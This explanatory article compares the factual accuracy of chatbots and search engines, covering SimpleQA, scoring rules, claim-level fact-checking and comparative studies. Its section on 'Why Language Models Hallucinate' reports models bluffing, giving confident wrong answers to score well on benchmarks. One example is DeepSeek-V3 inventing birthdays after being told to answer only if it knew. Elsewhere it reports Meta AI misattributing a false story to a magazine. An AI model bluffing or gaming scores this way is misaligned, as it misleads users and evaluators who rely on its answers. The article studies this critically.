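# Are chatbots more accurate than search engines, and why is code easier to check than facts?

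## What is being compared when a chatbot is set against a search engine?

A search engine such as Google or Bing responds to a query with a page of ranked links, each with a snippet of text from the linked page. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini responds to a question with prose generated by a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. People bring the same questions to both, about health, money or the news. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers have tried to find out which gives more accurate answers.

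Studies comparing chatbots with search engines differ a good deal in their findings, partly because they measured "accuracy" in different ways. Some counted true answers. Others checked whether the cited pages supported the answer, or whether people who used the tool ended up better off. Language models also write computer programs, and it is usually far easier to tell whether a program works than whether a paragraph of facts is right.

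### How each system arrives at its output

A search engine does much of its work before anyone types a query. Crawlers fetch pages from the web, and the engine stores them in an index. Software then ranks the indexed pages for each query. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* lists the factors in the ranking: the searcher's likely meaning, each page's relevance, quality and ease of use, and context such as location, so that "football" brings up the Chicago Bears in Chicago and soccer in London. The most basic sign of relevance is that the page contains the words of the query. One sign of quality is that other prominent websites link to it. A page with many such links is presumably more likely to be accurate than one picked at random, but none of these signals tests whether a particular sentence on the page is true.

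A chatbot without web access generates its reply from the question and its model's numerical parameters alone, with no pages to sort. Training adjusts these parameters, often billions of them, until the model predicts text well, and this process also encodes many facts in them. The parameters contain nothing about events after training ended, and the chatbot has no source to show.

In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in a set-up that let it choose whether to search the web. When they asked for the capitals of 249 countries and territories, it ran no searches and got every one right. But when they entered the trending query "ricky hatton cause of death" in September 2025, just after the boxer had died, it wrongly reported that he was alive.

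AI search combines the two techniques. Google has two such services, AI Overviews, which appear above the links on an ordinary results page, and the chat-style AI Mode. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, quoted at length in Schwartz (2026), *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, describes how an overview is produced. The system runs a search, checks that the ranked results fit the query, and passes snippets from them to the model. The model may then launch related searches, a step called "query fan-out". In its advice to website owners, Google gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The extra queries might cover the best herbicides or ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The model writes a single answer from this material, and the system links the answer to pages that support it. The general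 term for this method is retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) distinguish the overviews from chatbot answers based on training alone, because the overviews use retrieval. But retrieval does not guarantee a right answer. In the capitals test by Kirsten and colleagues, AI Overviews made the only mistake, giving Atlanta, the capital of the US state of Georgia, as the capital of the country.

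An overview also draws on pages that are not among the links beneath it. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google Search and the Gemini model, and compared the sources behind the results page, the overview and Gemini's reply. On average, only 18% of the pages that appeared in either the overview or the results page appeared in both. Query fan-out is one likely reason, since the extra searches find pages that the original query would not have ranked highly.

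Many chatbots can now search the web, and search engines often put a chatbot-like answer at the top of the results page. How often they do so depends heavily on the query. Grossman and colleagues got an AI Overview for 51.5% of a representative sample of real users' queries, whereas Xu and colleagues, who used trending queries from March and April 2026, got one for only 13.7%. Trending queries probably explain most of the gap, because Grossman and colleagues got an overview for just 8.1% of a separate set of them. In Xu and colleagues' sample, queries phrased as questions produced an overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the rest. Someone who types a full question into Google will therefore quite often see an AI answer first, so researchers who compare a chatbot with Google have to specify whether they counted that answer.

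### Getting an answer out of a results page

Even if they leave the overview out, the comparison is still difficult. If someone asks a chatbot "Can dogs eat grapes?", the reply contains a claim that a grader can mark right or wrong. The results page for the same question might have ten links, with three to warnings, one to a recommendation, and six to general pages on dog food that don't mention grapes. A grader can't mark that list right or wrong until somebody picks an answer from it.

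*Clinical Accuracy of Large Language Models and Google Search Responses* put 14 questions about postpartum depression to two chatbots and to Google in April 2023. Google returned an information card, a highlighted extract, or a plain list of links. For consistency, the researchers took the first response on the page and followed no links. Physicians then compared the Google and chatbot responses with the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists' answers to the same questions. This tests reasonably well what someone would learn from a glance at Google, but it is a poor test of what they could learn by clicking the links.

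Researchers can better address this difficulty by extracting an answer from each page in the list of search results, simulating a user who goes through the list from the top, or giving both tools to real people.

Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024), in *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, used software to extract answers from search results. They took 150 yes/no health questions from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, with reference answers that follow the medical consensus. For each question, they collected the top 20 results from Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. A program found the passage on each page closest to the question. They then used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to label the passage "yes", "no" or "no answer provided", and compared the label with the reference answer.

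The questions came in three sets of 50. At any given position in the ranking, the page returned for about 15 to 20 of the 50 questions gave no clear yes or no. The engines' share of correct results is about 60% to 70% if such pages count as failures, and between 80% and 90% if they are excluded. Both figures are based on the same pages, so a reader who sees one needs to know which counting rule was used.

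The same choice can bias a comparison with chatbots. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues required the language models to reply "yes" or "no", so the models could not decline to answer. Random guessing would get about half of such questions right, while a page with no answer scores zero under the stricter rule. They acknowledge that the extraction can also go wrong, because a language model reads the pages in place of a person.

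Fernández-Pichel and colleagues simulated two kinds of search engine user, both of whom skip pages that give no answer. The "lazy" user believes the first page with an answer, and the "diligent" user goes with the majority answer from three such pages. Neither closely resembles real people, who rephrase failed queries, distrust shabby websites, and sometimes give up or stick to what they already believed.

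Only a study with human participants captures all that, but its result mixes the quality of the tool with the skill of the person using it. The choice of outcome matters too. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment on AI Overviews by Agarwal and Sen, and the outcomes they report from it are clicks on ordinary links and user satisfaction. Neither measures accuracy, and a person can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

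Whichever method researchers choose, the results can also change from one test to the next. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated questions that called for "yes", "no" or "neither" after five minutes, the answer changed in up to 27% of cases, depending on the system. When they repeated queries two months apart, 18% of the web pages behind AI Overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for Google's ordinary results. A single reply is therefore one of several that a system could give. The systems themselves also change. Schwartz mentions a November 2026 update that brought a Gemini 4 model to Google Search, well after most of the published measurements.

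### Correct, supported, relevant, useful

Grapes can cause kidney failure in dogs, so the right answer to whether dogs can eat them is no. An AI search service might reply "No, grapes are poisonous to dogs" and link to a page on feeding puppies that never mentions grapes. That answer is correct, but its source doesn't support it. The service might instead reply "Yes, a few grapes make a good treat" and link to a pet blog that recommends this. That answer is false, even though its source fully supports it.

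An answer is correct if it agrees with the facts, and supported if it agrees with the page it cites. A grader can judge support from the answer and the page alone. To judge correctness, the grader also needs an independent way to know the facts, which in practice means a reference answer prepared beforehand.

A page is relevant if it bears on what the person wanted to know; matching the words of the query is not enough. Suppose someone wants to know whether red or white wine does more to prevent heart attacks. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge describe a document about a speech whose heart was an attack on the wine lobby for playing down the role of red and white wine in drunk driving. The document contains nearly all the right words but is useless to that person.

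Search researchers have traditionally scored engines by relevance. Human assessors mark each result as relevant or not, and a common summary of their marks is precision at k, the share of the top k results that they judged relevant:

precision at k = (number of relevant results among the top k) ÷ k

Precision at 10 is the share of the first ten links that are relevant, so seven relevant links give a score of 0.7. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, part of a 2008 textbook, explains that this kind of measure suits web search because users care about how many good results they find on the first page or the first few pages. Nobody has to estimate how many relevant pages exist in the whole collection, but that number still affects the score. If only eight documents are relevant to a query, even a perfect engine reaches a precision at 20 of just 0.4. Averages over many queries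 are unreliable for that reason, and the textbook calls the measure the least stable of those in common use.

A relevant page can also be wrong. The pet blog is squarely about dogs and grapes, so an assessor who judges by topic would count it as a success. Slides from NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, trace the practice to the Cranfield tradition, a style of evaluation that began with library experiments in the 1950s and 1960s and that treats similarity of topic as a stand-in for relevance. Critics replied, as the slides record, that similarity of topic is not the same as utility. It is not the same as truth either. In the health study of Fernández-Pichel and colleagues, 10% to 15% of the answers in the search results were wrong, though each came from a page that addressed the question. (They too report "precision", but theirs is the share of results with the correct answer,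 which is a different quantity from the textbook one.)

The NIST slides defend the Cranfield method on the grounds that it exists to compare search systems with one another and that its scores are relative. That defence is fair for comparing Google with Bing, but it does not justify treating a search engine with a precision of 0.7 as equal to a chatbot that answers 70% of questions correctly. Kirsten and colleagues point out that measures made for ranked lists do not apply directly to a single written answer.

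Usefulness concerns whether an answer helps the reader make better decisions, saves them time or leaves them satisfied. An owner whose dog has just swallowed a bunch of grapes needs to be told to ring a vet at once, and would get little from a correct, well-sourced paragraph on the chemistry of grapes. An owner who reads that grapes are a treat may be satisfied with the answer, even though grapes can poison dogs.

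Settling the grape question takes someone who can gather veterinary evidence and knows how to weigh it. Checking a program that sorts numbers takes no such expertise. If the program is given 5, 3 and 9, a second program can confirm in a fraction of a second that the output has the same numbers in rising order, and the check can be repeated as often as needed. A verifiable domain is a field in which people can check answers this easily and repeatably, without expert judgement. Much of programming comes closer to that than the questions people usually type into a search box.

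## How is the factual accuracy of a chatbot's answer measured?

Most questions people ask chatbots have no prepared reference answer, so researchers measure accuracy in two ways. Some ask only questions with one short answer, such as a name or a date. Others let the chatbot write at length and then check its statements one at a time.

### Short questions with one answer

The best-known test of short answers is SimpleQA, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released in late 2024. It has 4,326 questions, most of them obscure. One is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The correct answer is Michio Sugeno.

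*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI produced its test questions. A human trainer wrote a question and an answer, with a link to a page that supported the answer. Each question had to have a single answer that would never change. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" was too loose because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct, so the trainer had to ask for the city or the company. The trainer then looked at four replies from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one reply was wrong. A second trainer answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI dropped the question if the two trainers disagreed or if all their sources came from one website.

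As a last check, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the remaining questions and matched the reference answer on 94.4% of them. Wei and colleagues reviewed the mismatches and estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. One faulty question was about the year an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the exhibition had shown it in two different years.

A language model reads the question, the reference answer and the chatbot's reply, then grades the reply *correct*, *incorrect* or *not attempted*. Suppose the question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names him and doesn't contradict the reference answer is correct. "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is incorrect because it also gives a wrong name, even though the wrong name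 is hedged. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on only two.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) later cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They complain of wrong reference answers, but made most of their cuts for other reasons. The original was repetitive, with 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, for example. Removing questions that shared a source page or closely resembled one another left 2,664. The researchers removed another 809 because the source websites restrict how AI companies use their pages, and 637 to balance the topics and types of answer.

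Haas and colleagues then looked for conflicting sources and removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions, or 12%. That is four times OpenAI's estimate of the error rate. Part of the gap is probably due to their earlier filtering. Whenever they had a choice of which questions to keep, they favoured ones that leading models got wrong, and a good model will usually be marked wrong when the reference answer is mistaken. Finally, they dropped 73 of the easiest questions.

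The new version also changed how answers are marked. OpenAI's grader required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. A chatbot that put the number of UN Volunteers on certain missions in 2019 at 8,333 got no credit because the reference answer was 8,282. The new version accepts anything within about 1% for a number of that size. Adding such ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same questions from 56.5 to 58.4. A reply that lists several candidate answers without settling on one now counts as not attempted.

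Scores on these tests depend on how the questions were chosen. GPT-4o got 38% of the original SimpleQA questions right, but it named all 249 capitals in the test by Kirsten and colleagues. SimpleQA is much harder because its writers kept only questions that at least one OpenAI model had answered incorrectly. A score of 50% on such a test therefore doesn't mean that a chatbot gets half of people's everyday questions wrong. The scores are better suited to comparing models, though the choice of questions can bias those comparisons too. GPT-4o was one of three models that Haas and colleagues used to pick out hard questions, and it scored 3.5 points lower on their version than on the original.

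### What guessing does to a score

Suppose two chatbots have the same knowledge and are given the same 100 questions. Both answer the same 55 confidently and get 50 of those right. On the other 45, chatbot A guesses and gets 9 right, while chatbot B replies "I don't know".

| | A guesses | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59 | 50 |
| Incorrect | 41 | 5 |
| Not attempted | 0 | 45 |
| Accuracy (correct ÷ all questions) | 59% | 50% |
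| Accuracy among attempted questions | 59% | 91% |
| F-score | 59% | 65% |
| Points, losing 1 per error | 18 | 45 |
| Points, losing 9 per error | −310 | 5 |

A wins on plain accuracy and loses on everything else. Accuracy among attempted questions has an obvious flaw of its own, however: a chatbot that answered one question correctly and declined the other 99 would score 100%. SimpleQA's headline figure, the F-score, is a compromise between the two kinds of accuracy (their harmonic mean). With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect ones and *n* questions not attempted, it works out as

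F = 2c ÷ (2c + 2i + n)

Wei and colleagues point out a loophole in this formula. Guessing always raises a chatbot's expected F-score when it is more than 50% sure of the answer. The threshold is usually lower, because under the formula one more guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above half the current F-score. Chatbot B, at 65%, would gain on average from any guess with at least a one-in-three chance of being right.

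Deducting points for errors discourages guessing, but the test's designers have to decide how many points to deduct. If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining to answer earns 0, a 1-point penalty makes a guess worthwhile only when it is more likely right than wrong. A 9-point penalty makes it worthwhile only above 90% confidence, which would suit a question about drug doses better than one about football.

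The ranking of real models has also changed with the scoring method. When Haas and colleagues ran SimpleQA Verified in 2025, GPT-4o got 34.4% of all questions right and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 19.2%. But Claude attempted only about a third of the questions, and it got 54.1% of those right, against 35.5% for GPT-4o on the questions it attempted. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 1, Claude would have scored slightly above zero per 100 questions and GPT-4o about −28. The 54.1% and 35.5% cover different sets of questions, though, and Claude presumably skipped the ones it found hardest.

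Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that right-or-wrong scoring is one reason chatbots still make things up. Suppose a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, guessing scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" always scores 0. Guessing has the higher average score however small the chance of being right. Developers tune their models to do well on prominent benchmarks, and most of these score answers this way. Of ten that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. A model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that guesses.

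"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example of bluffing. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their remedy is to state the rule in the question itself. The model should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, because an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If its chance of being right is *q*, an answer earns on average

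q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

and this is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 gives 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and 0.9 gives 9. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to adopt such penalties, including tests of programming. They doubt that yet another specialised test of made-up answers would do much good while the famous ones reward bluffing. Nor does web access remove the incentive, since a guess still pays whenever the search turns up nothing.

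The arithmetic is sound, but it is less certain how much of chatbots' bluffing this explains, because Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, did not train a model under different scoring to see whether it bluffed less. The results of Haas and colleagues also suggest that developers have considerable freedom over how often their models decline to answer. Claude Opus 4 left 64.5% of the questions unanswered and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 1.1%, although their makers compete on many of the same benchmarks.

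Readers can't easily spot a guess that isn't marked as one. Wei and colleagues asked models from 2024 to state their confidence as a percentage. Answers given with higher confidence were correct more often, but the percentages were consistently too high. Readers have even less to go on when models aren't asked for their confidence. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones, but 75.3% of all wrong answers carried no hedge.

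Some testers now ask models to guess. The research group Epoch AI runs its own version of the Google test and, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, has told models since August 2026 that "There's no penalty for being wrong". Before that, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, so their accuracy scores reflected their willingness to answer as well as their knowledge. With the new instruction, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The instruction fits the explicit rules that Kalai and colleagues want, with the threshold set at zero. It gives a cleaner measure of what a model knows, but doesn't measure how often the model bluffs in ordinary use.

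### Long answers, claim by claim

Few people ask a chatbot only for a name or a date, but Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that is good at short answers also writes accurate long ones. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) points out that most benchmarks can't settle this because they test short and long answers separately and never check whether a model gives the same answer to the same question in both forms.

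A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, so the FActScore method (2023) splits it into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, and checks them separately. SAFE (2024) does the same using web search. Later methods mostly keep the sequence that *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sets out: extract the claims, look for evidence on each, give a verdict, and combine the verdicts.

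Take this made-up reply to someone who asks about Ricky Hatton:

> Ricky Hatton was a much-loved British boxer, born in Stockport in 1978. In 2005 he beat Kostya Tszyu in Manchester. Two years later he lost to Floyd Mayweather in New York.

**Extraction.** A language model splits the reply into claims. Here there are ten: Hatton was British; he was a boxer; he was born in Stockport; he was born in 1978; he beat Tszyu; that fight was in 2005; it was in Manchester; he lost to Mayweather; that fight was in 2007; it was in New York. The model leaves out "much-loved" because it is an opinion. *TriQua* (2026), a recent method, instructs the model to extract only what an outside fact-checker could in theory verify, and to use the original question for context. Each claim must also make sense on its own, so "he" becomes "Ricky Hatton" and "two years later" becomes "in 2007".

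**Evidence.** For each claim, a program searches a source such as Wikipedia or the whole web and collects short extracts.

**Verdict.** A second model, or the same one again, reads the extracts and labels the claim "supported" or "not supported". Nine claims pass, and the last fails because Hatton fought Mayweather in Las Vegas. "Supported" here means that the grader's own evidence backs the claim, regardless of any page the chatbot cited. The label is an imperfect stand-in for correctness, because "not supported" covers both false claims and true ones for which the search found no evidence.

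**Score.** The simplest formula is precision, which in this setting means

precision = supported claims ÷ all extracted claims

The reply about Hatton has a precision of 9 ÷ 10, or 90%. A reply that said only "Ricky Hatton was a boxer" would have scored 1 ÷ 1, or 100%. Precision has the same flaw as accuracy among attempted questions, because a chatbot is most likely to get a perfect score if it says almost nothing.

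The team behind SAFE dealt with this by adding a measure of how much the answer tells the reader. The tester picks a number *K*, the number of supported facts that a reader would want. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by *K*, and can't go above 1. The final score, called F1@K, is again a harmonic mean:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With *K* set to 10, the full reply has a precision and a recall of 0.9, so it scores 90%. The five-word reply has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.1, so it scores 18%. The scores depend heavily on *K*. Someone who only wanted to know what Hatton did for a living is better off with the five-word reply, even though it scores lower when *K* is 10.

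Researchers have since reworked most of the steps. FActScore's extraction suits only biographies, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026). SAFE added a check that each claim is relevant to the question, but the developers of VeriScore objected that this check also discarded many claims worth verifying. VeriScore, a 2024 method, reads the surrounding sentences and extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. *Distill and Align* argues that the claims should also suit the model that gives the verdict, because even a faithful claim is of little use if that model handles it badly.

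Checking each claim separately also takes a lot of work. The three sentences about Hatton need ten searches and ten verdicts, and a full-page answer might need a hundred of each. *ElementCheck* (2026) tries to reduce this work by checking the factual elements inside each sentence, such as names and dates, instead of rewriting the whole answer as separate claims.

Extraction seems fairly dependable. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of its authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, 13 made no sense on their own, and the model missed three others. The sample is small and they were checking their own method, but with so few errors, extraction is unlikely to be the main weakness on similar texts.

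Even a faithful extraction can split an answer into claims in more than one way. If the model had treated "British boxer" as one claim, the Hatton reply would have scored 8 out of 9, or 89%. The formula also counts every claim equally, so getting the city of a fight wrong lowers the score as much as getting the winner wrong. And a chatbot can raise its precision by padding an answer with well-known facts.

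### Recent scores, with and without the web

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F-score on SimpleQA Verified in September 2025, at 55.6. Three months later, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Figures for late 2026 are available from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that covers fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) presents it as a measure of both what a model can recall and whether it abstains when it should. The net score, which can range from −100 to 100, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, with no penalty for declining.

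Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the leading models scored only slightly above zero when the test came out in November 2025. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Anthropic's Claude models had the best net scores because they made fewer errors. A year later the top score was far higher, even though a revision in October 2026 had removed questions that had become too easy. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

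Fable 5.1 had the highest plain accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it answered about 59% correctly and only 5% incorrectly. As with chatbots A and B in the table, which model is "more accurate" depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among only the questions that a model did not get right, rather than among all questions. Chatbot A, which never abstained, would have a rate of 100%, and chatbot B a rate of 10%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% in September 2026, down from 92% for its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its accuracy also rose by 4 points, so the improvement did not come only from answering fewer questions. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest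 rate in November, at 4%. But it was not among the top three on the net score, and because it made so few errors, it must have got fewer than half of the questions right.

These scores measure what models can recall without looking anything up. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect results on SimpleQA Verified when models can use search tools. This is unsurprising, because every question has source web pages that contain the answer, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions in the original SimpleQA. Testers have nonetheless put SimpleQA questions to Google's AI Overviews.

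Models that can search still make errors on harder questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), from Google, averages a model's scores on four tests: answering from a supplied document, answering questions about images, answering without web access, and answering with search. For the test without web access, Google chose questions that interest many users and have answers in Wikipedia, and kept those that were difficult for models. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score in December 2025, at 68.8%. It scored 69.0% on documents and 46.1% on images, so its average on the other two tests must have been about 80%. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it made 35% fewer errors without web access and 55% fewer with search.

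## Which answers more questions correctly, a chatbot or a search engine?

Tests such as SimpleQA compare language models with one another, not with search engines. Fewer studies put the same questions to chatbots and search engines and mark the answers without involving human users. Their results conflict, partly because they treat missing answers differently.

### Seven language models against four search engines

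Fernández-Pichel and colleagues gave their 150 yes/no health questions to seven language models and the four search engines. The models ranged from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, to GPT-4 and MedLlama3, which is Meta's Llama 3 with extra medical training. Without web access, the models answered about 80% of the questions correctly, while 50% to 70% of the search results gave the right answer.

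Much of this gap came from pages that gave no answer, whereas the models always had to give one. The pages that did answer were right about as often as the models. Bing did slightly better than the other search engines, but the difference was not statistically significant. Results near the bottom of the top 20 were right about as often as those at the top.

The wording around a question made more difference. The researchers put each question to the models in three ways: alone, after a sentence introducing the user as a non-expert looking for medical advice online, and after an introduction describing a committee of leading experts who were reviewing the best research. These are the shares of the 50 questions from 2022 that each model got right:

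| Model | Question alone | Non-expert introduction | Expert introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 76% | 48% | 68% |
| text-davinci-003 | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Flan-T5 | 56% | 54% | 74% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 76% | 80% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 86% | 88% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 80% | 80% |
| MedLlama3 | 78% | 76% | 80% |

ChatGPT scored 14 points higher with an introduction that hardly any patient would type. When the user claimed to be a non-expert, text-davinci-002 did no better than a coin toss. GPT-4's accuracy seems to vary little with the introduction, but it answered only 68% of the 2021 questions correctly, even with the expert introduction.

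The researchers also gave five of the models passages from Google's top results. With the expert introduction, this raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 36% to above 70% on the 2021 questions. But on the 2020 questions, which were all about COVID-19, four of the five models did worse with a passage than with the question alone. With only 50 questions in each set, most of the changes were not statistically significant. The models hardly ever failed when given three correct passages, but their accuracy dropped when all three were wrong.

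Every model got the same one to three questions wrong in each set, with the number depending on the introduction. One common error was to contradict the medical consensus. For example, the clinical evidence is against using evening primrose oil to treat eczema, but when asked whether it can help, GPT-4 replied that some research suggests it may. The search engines also did badly on the hardest questions, with only 4% to 23% of their top ten results right, compared with 50% to 60% across all questions. Models and search engines probably pick up many of the same mistakes, because the models are trained on web pages and the engines index them.

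### Does it help to read more pages?

The study's "lazy" user trusts the first answer, and its "diligent" user the majority of the first three. Suppose the right answer is no, and the top five results look like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer on the page | none | yes | none | no | no |

The lazy user stops after two pages and gets the wrong answer. The diligent user reads all five, finds two that support "no" and one that supports "yes", and correctly answers "no".

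Diligent users in the study looked at 4.3 to 5.5 pages on average, compared with 1.4 to 2 for lazy users, but made no fewer wrong decisions. They also ran out of results more often before finding enough answers. Both kinds of user did worse than the language models, so pages without an answer don't explain the whole gap.

It is surprising that voting didn't help, because if three pages each had an independent 85% chance of being right, the majority would be right 94% of the time. Most likely, the pages are not independent. When one page about a remedy is wrong, others that rank highly for the same question tend to be wrong too, so a vote among them repeats the error.

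### Real queries in China

The models in that study are now old. In *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison with the same two simulated users. They used 12,165 yes/no questions from Chinese search logs, more than half of them about health, to test three search engines (Baidu, Bing and Sogou), the AI summaries on the same three sites, and three language models without web access (Qwen-Max, GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-R1). They collected the search results and summaries between January and March 2026. The language models could answer "uncertain", unlike those in the earlier study.

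| | Right when they gave an answer | Gave an answer | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines (lazy user) | 74–75% | 83–96% | 62–72% |
| AI summaries | 74% | 76–83% | 56–61% |
| Language models without web access | 73–79% | 43–76% | 34–55% |

The systems were about equally accurate when they gave an answer, but the search engines answered more often and so got more questions right overall. This reverses the earlier ranking, probably in large part because the systems could abstain.

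Whether search engines score better than chatbots depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Out of 100 questions, Baidu's results page gave the lazy user about 72 right answers and 24 wrong ones. Qwen-Max gave 34 right answers, 9 wrong ones and 57 uncertain ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, Baidu scores 48 and Qwen-Max scores 25. Qwen-Max scores higher only if a wrong answer loses more than about 2.6 points, which could be reasonable for some medical questions.

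All nine systems did worse when the right answer was no. With the lazy user, the search engines were right on more than 88% of the questions whose answer was yes, but on only 32% to 45% of those whose answer was no. Reading three pages raised accuracy on the "yes" questions above 91% but hardly changed it on the "no" questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that web pages are more likely to support a claim than to contradict it. Few people would write a page to say that a food has no effect on a disease. The three language models did better than the search engines on the "no" questions, but all scored below 65%.

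The overall scores are less impressive than they look. Yes was the right answer to 69% of the questions, so a system that always answered yes would have beaten every system except Baidu's results page. The reference answers are also open to doubt. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models tested, derived them from web passages that human annotators had matched to the queries. Using those passages may favour search engines that find similar pages. The program that labelled the search results agreed with human annotators on only 80% of a sample, so some of the engines' apparent errors may be labelling errors.

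### Questions built on a false story

Chatbots did better than search engines in a test from the summer of 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment by the American public broadcaster and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and a leading one, such as "why did this happen?". For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, so one leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it.

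The researchers put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian engine Yandex. NPR checked three things in each chatbot answer:

- whether it opened with an accurate yes or no, or challenged the misleading premise
- whether it accurately analysed the premise or its sources at any point
- whether it reached the right conclusion

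An answer that passed all three checks counted as a "debunk", one that failed all three counted as a complete failure, and anything in between counted as "muddled". A results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the false story uncritically.

The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. In *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), 12 of the 180 chatbot answers (7%) failed to challenge the story, compared with 18 of the 120 search results pages (15%).

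Both rules are lenient. A results page doesn't count as a failure if it has one good link, even if the reader clicks on a different one, and one sound remark, even a late one, keeps a chatbot's answer from counting as a complete failure. Asked about Ukrainian soldiers said to have stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the false story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It added only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. If muddled answers count as failures, the chatbots failed about a quarter of the time, but there is no equivalent figure for the results pages. The 30 failures also came from only 15 stories, so a few awkward stories could account for much of the gap. The total for search engines includes Yandex, so it may be a poor guide to Google alone.

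The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the chatbots. NPR collected 62 of them from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. Most debunked the story, but they left it unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed to debunk the story. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" responses still gave useful context and links.

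Chatbots have an advantage on questions with a false premise because they can point out the mistake. A search engine looks for pages that match the query, and "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" shares many of its words with articles that blame Ukraine. The engine can return a link to a correction, but the ranked list itself doesn't show that the question is mistaken. A chatbot can say so in its first sentence, and all six did for this question. People ask such questions after hearing a rumour, so the test is fair, but its result doesn't carry over to questions in general. The right answer to every neutral question was in effect no, which favours chatbots, whereas most of the questions used by Liu and colleagues had the answer yes, which favours search engines.

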